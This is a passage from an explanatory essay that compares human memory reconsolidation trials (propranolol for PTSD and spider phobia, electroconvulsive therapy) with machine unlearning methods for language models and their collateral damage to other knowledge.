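There are so few trials that the conclusion depends on which ones are included. The French trial is the best single test of the PTSD treatment, because it followed the Canadian procedure and most of its patients stayed in the trial. Its results give no good reason to think that propranolol adds much to the effect of recalling the traumatic memory by the end of treatment, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

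### Spiders, and the encounter afterwards

Fears of a specific thing are easier to test, since a researcher can watch whether someone approaches it. Soeter and Kindt (2015) studied people who feared spiders but did not necessarily have a diagnosed phobia. The participants spent about two minutes near a tarantula, and some then took propranolol. Days later, those who had taken the drug approached the spider they had earlier shrunk from. They still said they were just as afraid of spiders, but reported less fear when asked again at three months. The benefits lasted a year. Participants who took a placebo, or propranolol without the tarantula, did not improve.

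As in the startle experiments, people reacted less fearfully before they believed they were less afraid. They may have needed to see themselves approach a spider to believe it.

Peters, Filmer and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention is crucial*. They recruited 69 people with diagnosed spider phobia. Each participant stood before an open terrarium, hands on a glass box at its entrance, while a researcher sprayed the tarantula with water to make it move. Within five minutes, the participants took 40 milligrams of propranolol or a placebo. Two days later, one propranolol group and the placebo group were tested on how close they dared to go to spiders. A second propranolol group did not encounter spiders in the laboratory for four weeks.

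At two days, propranolol had no clear advantage. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was 1.5 in its favour, and a value of 1 favours neither. People on placebo had improved too. Over the following year, however, people who had taken propranolol and encountered spiders after two days approached the tarantula more than the placebo group (Bayes factor 35) and more than the group that waited four weeks (Bayes factor 52). The group that waited did no better than placebo over the year, and its members reported more fear for some weeks after their delayed encounter.

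If propranolol had removed the fear, a four-week delay should not have mattered. Peters and colleagues conclude that the drug and the reminder are not enough by themselves, and that people also need to discover the change soon afterwards.

The trial doesn't show why timing mattered. Nobody took a placebo and then waited four weeks, so an early encounter with spiders might help regardless of the drug. The encounter was also a form of exposure, and the benefit could have come from extinction. Heart rate and blood pressure fell in all three groups, with no sign of a larger fall on propranolol, so the usual physical check didn't confirm that the drug had taken effect. Only 51 people returned in person after a year. Still, exposure alone doesn't easily explain a lasting difference between two groups that both encountered spiders at two days.

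Two other studies from the same laboratory, one on fear of spiders and one on fear of public speaking, found large reductions in fear but no reliable advantage of propranolol over placebo. *Perioperative Propranolol Against Dental Anxiety*, a trial in people whose fear of the dentist began with a traumatic experience, also found no significant difference between propranolol and placebo.

### Memory for stories and finger movements

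The propranolol trials mostly measured fear, but Kroes and colleagues (2014), in *An electroconvulsive therapy procedure impairs reconsolidation of episodic memories in humans*, targeted the content of a memory. About 40 depressed patients watched two upsetting stories as slide shows. A week later, the researchers reminded them of one story, and most of the patients, those in the treatment groups, then had electroconvulsive therapy under anaesthetic.

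The next day, patients answered multiple-choice questions about the story they had been reminded of no better than chance, but they still remembered the other story. A separate group took the test soon after waking from the treatment and remembered both stories about equally well. A third group was given the reminder but not the treatment, and showed no such loss. The amnesia therefore affected the recalled memory and took time to appear, as reconsolidation theory predicts.

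This result is closer to unlearning than any result with propranolol, because the patients lost facts and not just a feeling. It also differs from the 1976 study, in which electroconvulsive treatment left recalled material intact. But the groups were small, and the patients who had no shock also had no anaesthetic, so the experiment does not show which of the two interfered with the memory. The memory of a week-old slide show is also much easier to disrupt than that of a trauma someone has relived for years.

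Evidence from studies of motor skills has held up less well. In 2003, Walker and colleagues taught people to tap a sequence with their fingers. A day later, participants rehearsed it briefly and immediately learned a second sequence. Their accuracy on the first sequence then dropped, which suggested that rehearsal had made the old skill unstable and that learning the new one had interfered with it. Researchers often cited this as a demonstration of reconsolidation in humans.

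Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks (2016), in *Postretrieval new learning does not reliably induce human memory updating via reconsolidation*, repeated the experiment four times with 64 people in all and did not find the loss. In three further experiments with 48 people, using sequences like telephone numbers and passwords, recall seemed to protect the old memory. These results remove one of the better-known reasons for believing that ordinary recall leaves human memories open to rewriting. They don't show that drugs fail, because the experiments used new learning to interfere with memory.

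### The dispute over replication

Attempts to repeat the startle result have also failed. *Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural Interventions during Reconsolidation* describes one in which the propranolol and placebo groups showed the same pattern, so the drug could not explain it. Both groups reacted no more strongly to the recalled fear cue than to a safe one, but they reacted more strongly to a fear cue they had not recalled. In the propranolol group alone, this had at first looked like a success.

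*In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* reports another failure, from the laboratory that had produced the original result. Propranolol did not reduce fear whether the reminder came in the training room or in a new setting. The researchers concluded that neither reminder had made the memory unstable, but warned that participants had learned the fear only weakly.

Schroyens, Beckers and Luyten (2023) criticise this kind of reasoning in *Appraising reconsolidation theory and its empirical validation*. They argue that the theory and its boundary conditions (the circumstances in which a memory is supposed to become unstable) are so vague that almost no result could refute it. Like Elsey, they worry that another process might cause the same forgetting.

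Defenders reasonably reply that memories differ in age and strength, and that if recall always made them unstable, everyday reminders would put useful knowledge at constant risk. A drug that works only under certain conditions will fail outside them, and those failures are weak evidence about whether it works within them. Peters and colleagues give this as a reason for using a more demanding reminder with diagnosed phobias than Soeter and Kindt had used with milder fears. However, a longer reminder may turn into exposure therapy.

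The reply is scientific only if researchers name the right number of reminders before the experiment, so that a wrong prediction counts against them. Stemerding and colleagues found no benefit from two reminders, which is evidence of this kind.

Researchers also need a sign that the memory has become unstable, and this sign must not depend on the outcome. Kindt's measure, the change in people's expectation of a shock, could provide one in the laboratory. If expectations change and the drug is in the body but the fear survives, that result should count against the theory. Without such a sign, the theory's defenders can explain every failure by saying that the reminder didn't make the memory unstable. Trials in patients are especially prone to this problem because they have no molecular or real-time marker of reconsolidation, as Peters and colleagues acknowledge.

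One trial tests a boundary condition in people with PTSD. According to BiotechHunter's *Mismatch vs. Standard Intervention During Memory Reconsolidation Blockade With Propranolol*, the researchers plan to enrol 80 patients, who take propranolol before each of six weekly recall sessions. One group gets the standard treatment, in which patients read their account the same way each time. For the other group, the researchers build a different surprise into each session. If surprise is what makes a memory unstable, the second group should react less to reminders of their trauma afterwards than the first. But surprise might also make recall a better treatment without any drug, and only a placebo group given the same surprises could rule that out.

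## How unlearning changes a language model

In the propranolol trials, researchers judged the treatment by patients' symptoms and by how close people would go to a spider. The standard for unlearning is stricter because the altered model should behave exactly like one that never trained on the unwanted text. To meet that standard, Rita Magil's treatment would have had to make her behave exactly as she would have if she had never been in the crash, which is far more than it offered her.

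### The retrained model as the ideal

Developers divide the training data into a forget set, whose influence they want to remove, and a retain set, on which the model must still perform well. Retraining from scratch on the retain set alone is, by definition, correct unlearning.

Xu and colleagues give the exact version. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. Exact unlearning therefore requires the whole range of possible outcomes to match:

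distribution of unlearned weights = distribution of weights retrained on the retain set

Identical answers to a list of test questions would not establish this, because two models can agree on the list and differ elsewhere.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) describes retraining modern language models for every removal request as computationally prohibitive. Most unlearning methods are instead designed to approximate the result of retraining with a short period of further training.

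When nobody can list the documents that gave a model an ability, such as writing a computer virus, developers can't retrain it without them, even with a larger budget. In such cases there is no definite retrained model to compare the unlearned model with, and Xu and colleagues say the request has to specify its own target and standard of comparison.

Even when researchers can retrain a model without the data it should forget, the result may not be what they want. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) examined this with TOFU, a test built on the biographies of 200 invented authors. An ordinary model has no information about these authors, so researchers can use little compute to train one copy on all the biographies and another with some left out. The second copy was not trained on the biography of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, whose father is a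 civil engineer and whose mother is unemployed. It described her father as a renowned makeup artist and her mother as a research scientist. GPT-4o judged 74 percent of this copy's answers about the omitted authors to be hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. A model that perfectly imitated this copy, the ideal for unlearning, would therefore hallucinate too. Yuan and colleagues prefer a different goal, which is for the model to spread its probability as evenly as possible across all possible next tokens when it processes text from the forget set.

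### A forget loss and a retain loss

Most methods start from the original weights and use gradient descent to reduce a weighted sum:

total loss = (forget weight × forget loss) + (retain weight × retain loss)

Each method defines the forget loss differently, but it is low when the model no longer handles the forget set as it used to. The retain loss is often the ordinary prediction loss on retain examples, though some developers instead measure how far the model's probabilities on those examples have drifted from the original model's. The weights on the two losses set the balance between removal and preservation.

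Putting more weight on retention can improve forgetting, up to a point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, varied the retain weight on TOFU while keeping the forget weight fixed. Raising it from 0 to 2 improved both general performance and forgetting, but raising it to 5 made forgetting worse. They suggest that a moderate retain loss preserves the model's sentence patterns, so that it gives a well-formed wrong answer, as a retrained model would, rather than the gibberish it may produce without that loss.

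### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent needs only the forget set. It reverses ordinary training by using this forget loss:

forget loss = log(probability of the forget answer)

Lowering the logarithm of the answer's probability makes the answer less likely. The logarithm has no lowest value. It is about −4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and −9.2 at 0.0001, so training can always lower it further and has no natural end.

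Gradient ascent also pushes weakly while the answer is likely and strongly once it is already unlikely. A model gives every possible token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. For a single-token answer with probability p, gradient ascent pushes the score down in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.1 when the answer's probability is 90 percent and 0.91 once it has dropped to 9 percent. Eldan and Russinovich noticed the slow start when they considered this method for the Harry Potter books. It would take very many steps to make "Ron" unlikely as the name of Harry's best friend, and then the model would switch to "Hermione".

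Unlearning usually ends in what Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse. When they tried to remove 1 percent of the authors in the TOFU benchmark, forgetting was best at the sixth training step and then deteriorated sharply. The model's general ability can also fall to nothing, and adding a retain loss doesn't reliably prevent this. Yuan and colleagues asked a model trained with both a forget loss and a retain loss where to find the Eiffel Tower. It correctly named Paris, then kept repeating the word "work". Developers can stop training early, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern they could use to decide when.

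### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is Zhang and colleagues' remedy. They adapted it from a common way of training assistants, in which the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. NPO keeps only the rejected answer, which is the one to forget, and compares the changing model with the original. Let r be the answer's new probability divided by its old one:

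NPO forget loss = (2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

Here β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Unlike the loss in gradient ascent, this one has a floor, because it approaches zero as r does. The resulting update is the gradient ascent update multiplied by a weight:

weight = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

| New probability ÷ old (r) | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 1 | NPO, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
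| 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

If the original probability of a one-token answer was 0.9, gradient ascent and NPO both start by pushing its score down with a force of 0.1. By the time the probability has fallen to 0.009, gradient ascent pushes with a force of 0.99, about ten times its initial force, while NPO with β = 1 pushes with a force of 0.02. Pushing harder at this point would barely lower the answer's probability, but it would keep disturbing weights that the model needs for other things. NPO slows the collapse by pushing less. The last column shows that a small β removes most of this protection, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

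Zhang and colleagues also proved a result for logistic regression, a much simpler model. The distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. The proof doesn't cover language models, but their experiments on language models gave similar results. When the task was to forget 10 percent of the TOFU authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that met the test's threshold for forgetting while largely preserving general performance. When the retain loss was weighted more heavily, the same method could forget 90 percent of the authors.

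NPO still doesn't specify what the model should produce instead. Di Gennaro and colleagues point out that the probability taken from the original answer may go to a few alternatives, to many, or to nonsense. When Yuan and colleagues asked a model treated with NPO to name an author born in Kuwait City, it answered "Fatima Al-Sabah" instead of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Developers can train the model to answer "I don't know", but Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way often gave similar replies to common-sense questions too.

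### Replacement with generic answers

Eldan and Russinovich dealt with this problem by choosing where the probability should go. They had no model that was unfamiliar with the novels, so they estimated in two ways what such a model would have predicted and combined the results.

One method replaced distinctive terms in the Harry Potter books with ordinary ones. GPT-4 identified about 1,500 of these terms and suggested substitutes, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. Given the altered passages, the original model made predictions that had less to do with the books.

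The other way was to make the model worse before making it better. Eldan and Russinovich trained a copy further on the novels, so that it brought up Harry Potter at the slightest excuse. Any token whose score rose in this copy was probably tied to the books, so they marked it down:

generic score = score on the disguised text − 5 × (rise in score in the over-trained copy)

A fall in score counted as no change. If "Ron" scored 10 on the disguised text and 11 in the over-trained copy, its generic score would be 5, and a neutral word such as "her", whose score stayed at 8, would replace it. Finally, they trained the original model for roughly 150 steps on the real text of the novels, using these generic choices as the correct answers. After 120 steps, the probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" had fallen from 0.22 to practically zero, and that of "the" had risen from 0.09 to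 0.57.

Applied naively, the substitutions teach the model that someone called Harry introduces himself as Jon, so Eldan and Russinovich had to exclude repeated names from the training signal. The finished model still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools. It also gave confident false answers. *The Frontier of Data Erasure*, a 2024 survey, reports one answer that J.K. Rowling did not write the series and another that no such series existed.

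Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge that the Harry Potter novels were a convenient target because they are full of distinctive names. A chemistry textbook has far fewer words like "Quidditch", and its ideas appear in ordinary language that the model must still use for other subjects.

### Misdirecting the internal state

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) intervenes before the model has chosen any words. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer hands the next a long list of numbers for every token. That list is the model's internal state. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, trained models to scramble this state on dangerous material while keeping it the same on harmless text:

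forget loss = average squared distance between the new state on forget text and c × u

retain loss = average squared distance between the new and original states on retain text

The vector u is a random direction, drawn once and held fixed, and c sets how far along u the state should be. Li and colleagues collected biology papers and documents about hacking for the forget set. They used Wikipedia text for the retain set because harmless texts on the same subjects as the forget set tended to reteach the model the unwanted knowledge. They needed to change only the chosen layer and the two before it.

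One unlearning method cut the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology from 63.7 to 31.2 percent, where guessing would give 25. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent. SCRUB, an older method, left the biology score at 43.8 percent and lowered the MMLU score to 51.2 percent.

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, explain why the answers go wrong. If the training succeeds, the later layers receive almost the same vector for every token of forget text, which leaves the model little information for choosing an answer. Its confidence drops, and it produces errors or nonsense. They also found a weakness in the middle and later layers, where the state is often already longer than c. When it is, the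 forget loss doesn't settle at a low value. Their variant fixes this by adjusting c to the length of the state.

A random push changes the state without regard to what its different parts represent. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) identifies this as a problem when a model's representations of dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap. Li and colleagues' models did lose some knowledge of introductory virology along with the dangerous material.

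### What the standard tests measure

TOFU, MUSE and WMDP remain the usual tests of unlearning in 2026, but they have different targets, so a method's success on one is weak evidence that it will succeed on the others.

TOFU measures how closely an unlearned model matches a retrained one. For each question, researchers divide the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct answer. The ratio is well below 1 if the model can distinguish the correct answer from the wrong ones, and near 1 if it can't. A statistical test then compares the unlearned and retrained models, and a p-value above 0.05 counts as meaningful forgetting. This rule is lenient when the forget set is small, because a high p-value may only mean that there were too few questions to reveal a difference. One percent of TOFU, for example, is two authors and 40 questions.

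MUSE uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Researchers check whether the model still reproduces the material, whether an outsider could tell that the material had been in the training data, and how well the model keeps its other abilities. The conference version of WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy by Li and colleagues, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, so a low score suggests that the model would be less useful for an attack, though WMDP doesn't test any attack directly.

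*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) separates two tasks that these tests mix together. "Untraining" removes the influence of particular documents, which is close to what TOFU and the MUSE news articles test. "Unlearning", in the paper's narrower sense, removes a concept or ability wherever it came from, as WMDP requires. The retraining ideal fits untraining much better than it fits this kind of unlearning.

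In their September 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues sort the evidence for a successful removal by the question it answers:

- Efficacy: how much of the target's influence is left?
- Specificity: has unrelated or neighbouring knowledge stayed the same?
- Utility: can the model still do its other tasks?
- Robustness: does the removal survive deliberate attempts at recovery?
- Persistence: does it last through later updates and use?

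Xu and colleagues' survey adds completeness as a criterion, which matters for products that also keep information outside the weights. Existing tests cover efficacy and utility best. Xu and colleagues found no qualifying test of robustness or persistence in TOFU. MUSE tracks general ability over a series of removal requests but doesn't check whether earlier targets have come back. Li and colleagues retested a model after further training on the cybersecurity material it had unlearned, which Xu and colleagues count as limited evidence on persistence.

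Robustness matters because small amounts of loosely related training can reverse unlearning, as Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. But Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests of unlearning introduce substantial new information into the model, so a model that recovers knowledge during a test may have learned it again rather than kept it.

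Which method ranks highest can also depend on how the measurements are combined into one score. Xu and colleagues describe a comparison on TOFU in which RMU suppressed memorised content more than SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, but ranked lower once the score included privacy and general ability. A third method suppressed the target strongly but scored poorly on privacy, and it rose in the ranking when the researchers left privacy out of the score. Ataee and Triantafillou compared 12 methods and found that some with similar forgetting scores had changed the model's weights in very different ways.

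### A fact or a response

Most of this work targets facts, whereas propranolol targets a response. The mathematics also allows unlearning to target behaviour. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes the forget data for RMU as containing either knowledge or behaviour, and a developer could in principle fill a forget set with examples of an unwanted habit. But the retraining standard would then be a poor guide, because a model that kept every fact about Hogwarts and merely stopped mentioning it would differ greatly from one that was never trained on the books.

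An experiment on Gemma 3, an open model from Google, comes closer to what happened to Magil. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing a single internal feature specific to French stopped the model from producing French but left its comprehension of French and its general reasoning intact. This kind of result was a success for Magil, but it would be a failure for a developer who wants to remove dangerous instructions, because the knowledge is still in the model and can be recovered.

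## What else is lost when one piece of knowledge is removed

To remove dangerous instructions from a model, and not just stop it from producing them, a developer has to change weights that the model also uses for other things. A memory small enough to work out by hand shows why this damages other knowledge.

### A memory with two facts

Suppose the whole memory is one matrix W, a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another. A question goes in as a vector called a key, and the answer comes out as a second vector. The key k1 stands for "Harry Potter's best friend" and returns v1, "Ron". The key k2 stands for "Sherlock Holmes's best friend" and returns v2, "Watson":

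W k1 = v1 and W k2 = v2

Both keys have length 1. Their overlap, ρ, is 0 if the questions have nothing in common and approaches 1 as they become the same question. These two would overlap a good deal, since both ask about the best friend of a fictional hero. To delete Ron, we subtract the answer that the matrix gives to k1:

new W = W − (W k1)k1ᵀ

The question about Harry now returns zero, so the fact is gone. But the question about Holmes returns something different too:

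(new W) k2 = v2 − ρv1

The error term ρv1 is the collateral damage. Suppose the two answers also have length 1 and are perpendicular. With an overlap of 0.1, the error is a tenth as long as the correct answer and turns it by about 6 degrees, so "Watson" is probably still the closest match. With an overlap of 0.6, the error turns the answer by 31 degrees, and in a memory with thousands of answers, another name might now be closer.

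Deleting a large forget set can also seriously damage a fact that is only slightly related to each item in it, because the small overlaps add up. For example, if we delete 36 facts whose keys each overlap k2 by 0.1, and those keys and answers are all perpendicular to one another, the total error is √36 × 0.1 = 0.6.

We can protect Watson by replacing k1ᵀ in the subtraction with uᵀ, where u doesn't overlap k2 at all:

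u = (k1 − ρk2) / (1 − ρ²)

Ron still disappears, and Watson is unchanged. This is roughly what a retain loss is for. But u is longer than k1, so this deletion can do more damage to facts that nobody thought to protect. If ρ = 0.6 and a third key overlaps k1 by 0.6 but doesn't overlap k2, the simple deletion gives the third key's answer an error of 0.6, and the deletion that protects Watson gives it an error of 0.94.

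A language model has many matrices, with other operations between them, and training doesn't subtract facts this neatly. But the toy memory suggests that damage to other knowledge should grow with its overlap with the target, and that knowledge close to the target but missing from the retain set should be especially likely to be damaged. Researchers have tested both ideas.

### Six models that differ in entanglement

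Entanglement is the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share structure inside a model. Researchers had long suspected that it makes unlearning more harmful, but they had tested this only by changing the data or the unlearning method. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested it by changing the model.

Researchers trained six small models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. Biology articles made up about 3.7 percent of the text. The researchers let those articles change only a small reserved group of weights for part of the training, ranging from none of the steps in the first model to the last 20 percent in the second, and so on up to all of them in the sixth. As this share increased, the models' internal states for biology and for other subjects moved further apart on three different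 measures, with the biggest jump between 40 and 60 percent.

Wybitul and colleagues then tried to remove knowledge of biology from every model with three unlearning methods. To compare the damage at an equal amount of forgetting, they measured it when the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4. At that point, the model gave the true next token about two-thirds of its earlier probability.

With a form of gradient ascent, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much performance on the retained subjects as the ordinary model did. The ratio was about the same with RMU, the method that scrambles the internal state, but RMU did very little damage to any of the models, and one lightly separated model did as well as the most separated ones. The third method moves the weights as far as it can from their original values while training on the retain set. With this method, the ordinary model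 lost only about 1.3 times as much as the most separated models, and the error ranges overlapped, so the result would not be convincing by itself.

The researchers also tested medicine, chemistry and earth science, which are close to biology but were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. These subjects were damaged more than the retained ones, as we would expect from the toy memory. Separation again reduced the damage about fourfold with gradient ascent, but the results with RMU showed no clear pattern.

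Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. They changed the training procedure, which may have altered other properties of the models. One obvious candidate is the location of knowledge, because the procedure also concentrates biology in a few weights, which might make it easier to remove. The models are also tiny by current standards. Still, all six had the same data and went through the same unlearning, so the difference in damage must come from how the models were built.

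### Well-connected facts

Facts within a forget set are also connected to one another, some more than others. In the Harry Potter novels, for example, Ron Weasley appears with dozens of other characters, but a shopkeeper in a single chapter appears with few. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2026) tested whether these connections predict which facts survive unlearning. They used four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters and two subjects, the Harry Potter novels and the US senators of 2000 to 2010.

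For the novels, they built a network of 1,296 characters, places, objects and events, with a link between any two that occur in the same chapter. They then scored each prompt by the names in it:

connection score = sum over the names of (times mentioned × 0.85^steps)

Here "steps" is the number of links from that name to the nearest central character. A prompt with one mention of Harry and one of someone two steps from the nearest central character scores 1 + 0.72 = 1.72. The table gives the correlation between this score and correct recall.

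| Condition | Correlation with recall |
| --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After replacement with generic answers | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After gradient ascent with a retain penalty | −0.14 to −0.25 |

Before unlearning, the models recalled well-connected facts more often than others. This pattern weakened but held after Eldan and Russinovich's method of training on generic answers. After gradient ascent, it reversed for both subjects and all four models. The best-connected facts were the most likely to be lost, and the models were more likely to make something up in their place.

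Shah and colleagues suggest that a well-connected fact shares weights with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent on each of those facts damages it again. The damage adds up in the same way as the 36 small overlaps. The effect is modest, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in recall.

They also tried to show that connection causes the difference, by rewriting prompts to name more or fewer people and things. When they added names to poorly connected prompts, recall rose from 11 to 69 percent after the generic-answer method and fell from 13 to 4 percent after gradient ascent. But the rewriting changed more than the connection score. One prompt said that Ted Kennedy voted against "the bill", and the new version gave the model much more information by naming the 2003 Medicare act and three senators who joined him. The experiment is therefore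 good evidence that wording affects recall, but weaker evidence about how the model stores the facts.

The score also covers only links within the forgotten subject, so it leaves out the connections that matter most for collateral damage, such as those between the novels and a model's knowledge of boarding schools, owls or British trains. Because it is based entirely on text, two models that organise the same facts differently inside would get identical scores. Each of Shah and colleagues' measures of connection, used alone, predicted recall barely better than chance, perhaps because the two methods have opposite effects that partly cancel out.

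### How far the damage reaches

Shah and colleagues report that their altered models kept 93 to 95 percent of their original performance on a general test. A model can keep a high average score and still do much worse in one area. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives separate scores for several kinds of knowledge after a model has unlearned some of the invented authors in TOFU. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

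| Method | Authors to forget | Other invented authors | Real authors | World facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85 | 86 | 89 | 86 |
| Gradient ascent | 63 | 61 | 35 | 71 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 15 | 73 | 71 | 81 |
| Negative preference optimization | 16 | 74 | 83 | 83 |

Plain gradient ascent removed the least target knowledge and caused the most collateral damage. The model still answered 63 percent of the questions it should have forgotten, yet its score on real authors had collapsed. A better method can therefore remove more of the target knowledge with less collateral damage. Even the best method in the table, though, lowered the model's score by 12 points on the other invented authors, whom it was supposed to remember.

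*PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) measured how the damage changes with distance from the target. The researchers sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and made 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They compared the model's perplexity before and after each removal. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so it doubles when the model gives each true next token half as much probability.

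Gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity 5.2-fold on the forgotten passages, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic, and 2.4-fold on unrelated topics. The model also lost usable knowledge, as its accuracy on quiz questions fell by 9.3 percentage points for the forgotten passages, 3.6 for the same topic, and 2.9 for unrelated topics. Surprisingly, accuracy fell almost as much on unrelated topics as on the same topic.

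This was a harsh test because the gradient ascent had no retain loss. Su and colleagues also ran the quiz on only one model with one method. The two gentler methods in the study did far less damage, but they also affected the target much less, raising perplexity on the forgotten passages by at most 65 percent. In every setting, though, damage was greatest on the target, smaller on the same topic, and smallest but still present elsewhere.

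### Predicting the damage

Unlearning a model and testing it afterwards is expensive, so it would help to know beforehand which removals are risky. Su and colleagues trained simple statistical models to predict this ratio:

damage ratio = rise in loss on other text ÷ rise in loss on the forget set

A ratio of 0 means the model got no worse on the other text, and a ratio of 1 means it got as much worse on that text as on the target. The average figures for Llama above imply a ratio slightly above one half for unrelated topics.

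The predictions used only features of the two sets of passages, such as length, vocabulary and similarity in meaning. The most useful feature was the distance in meaning between the average forget passage and the average passage in the other set, and greater distance predicted less damage.

It isn't clear how well the predictions work. A rank correlation measures how closely the order of cases by predicted damage matches their order by actual damage, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. Su and colleagues report rank correlations between 0.54 and 0.59 in one comparison on Llama, but as high as 0.93 elsewhere, apparently from the same kind of test. Even at the lower values, the predictions would help a developer decide which removals to check first.

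More basically, an audit that looks only at text can't account for how a model was trained. Wybitul and colleagues' six models were trained on the same articles and made to unlearn the same ones, so such an audit would predict the same damage for all six unless someone recalibrated it on each model. The actual damage differed up to fourfold. Similarity between texts is still a clue to entanglement.

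Some examples are also harder to remove than others. Feng and colleagues borrowed the idea that mild brain injuries tend to spare long-established memories and disrupt recent ones. They added small random changes to a model's weights and measured how much the probability of each example changed. Examples whose probability barely changed needed more training steps to remove. These tended to be common, predictable sentences, while sentences with rare words or complicated grammar were easier to remove. The paper's mathematical explanation is shaky because it treats the logarithm of a probability as the probability itself, so the claim rests on experiments with small samples.

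The order of removal also mattered. When Feng and colleagues had gradient ascent favour the easier examples, accuracy on real authors ended at 51 percent instead of 35. With negative preference optimization, it ended at 89 percent, the same as before unlearning.

Feng and colleagues also say that examples with strong links to others are harder to unlearn, which seems to contradict what Shah and colleagues found with gradient ascent. The two findings could be compatible because the experiments differed. Feng and colleagues counted the steps needed to remove one example at a time, and a fact with many links may be harder to remove that way. Shah and colleagues removed a whole subject at once, so the same links would have exposed the fact to damage from all its neighbours. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

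### Neurons with one job

If each neuron in a model dealt with a single concept, a developer might hope to remove a concept by switching off its neurons and leave everything else intact. A neuron here is a unit that computes one number from the model's internal state and adds a fixed vector to that state in proportion to the number. Several findings from 2026 suggest that neurons mix unrelated concepts much less than many researchers had believed.

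In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90 percent of the neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative values are counted separately, and that about another 7 percent have two related jobs. He presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentage depends on how many of a neuron's weak responses one counts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic studied neurons' contributions to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

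These results are compatible with entanglement, as one of Shone and Dunlap's own examples shows. A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B makes the model more likely to produce the word "John", both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has one clear function, but two unrelated subjects depend on it, so a developer who switched it off to weaken the model's knowledge of hacking would also weaken its knowledge of the Bible.

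Two subjects are entangled if they share parts, even if every part has a clear purpose. Facts also depend on many parts. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that those neurons generally represented related concepts. Removing a fact by changing those neurons could therefore damage the model's knowledge of the related concepts.

Entanglement may also arise outside the neurons. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linsefors argues that models probably pack extra concepts into the layers' shared internal state, using almost perpendicular directions, but don't do this in the neurons. If so, the overlaps in the toy memory correspond to overlaps between directions in the internal state. Wybitul and colleagues measured entanglement in that state, not in individual neurons, so their results and Cammarata's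 could both be right.

It's also uncertain how far this tidy picture extends to larger models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted the neurons that each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so tracing everything a removal might affect would take more work.

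Readable neurons could still make removal safer. Arora, Wu and colleagues used them to trace which parts of a model produce a given answer (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). A developer could in principle trace both the knowledge to be removed and the knowledge to be kept, and look for neurons that both rely on. This would reveal differences between models that an audit of the texts misses.

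### How forgetting spreads in people

In people, recalling one memory can also make related memories harder to recall. Suppose someone studies the pairs fruit–orange and fruit–banana, then practises recalling only "orange". Later they tend to have more trouble recalling "banana" than words from a category they did not practise. Psychologists call this retrieval-induced forgetting. They disagree about whether the brain actively inhibits "banana" or the strengthened "orange" just interferes with recalling it. Related items are also lost in the toy memory, but there the cause is deleting a neighbour rather than strengthening one.

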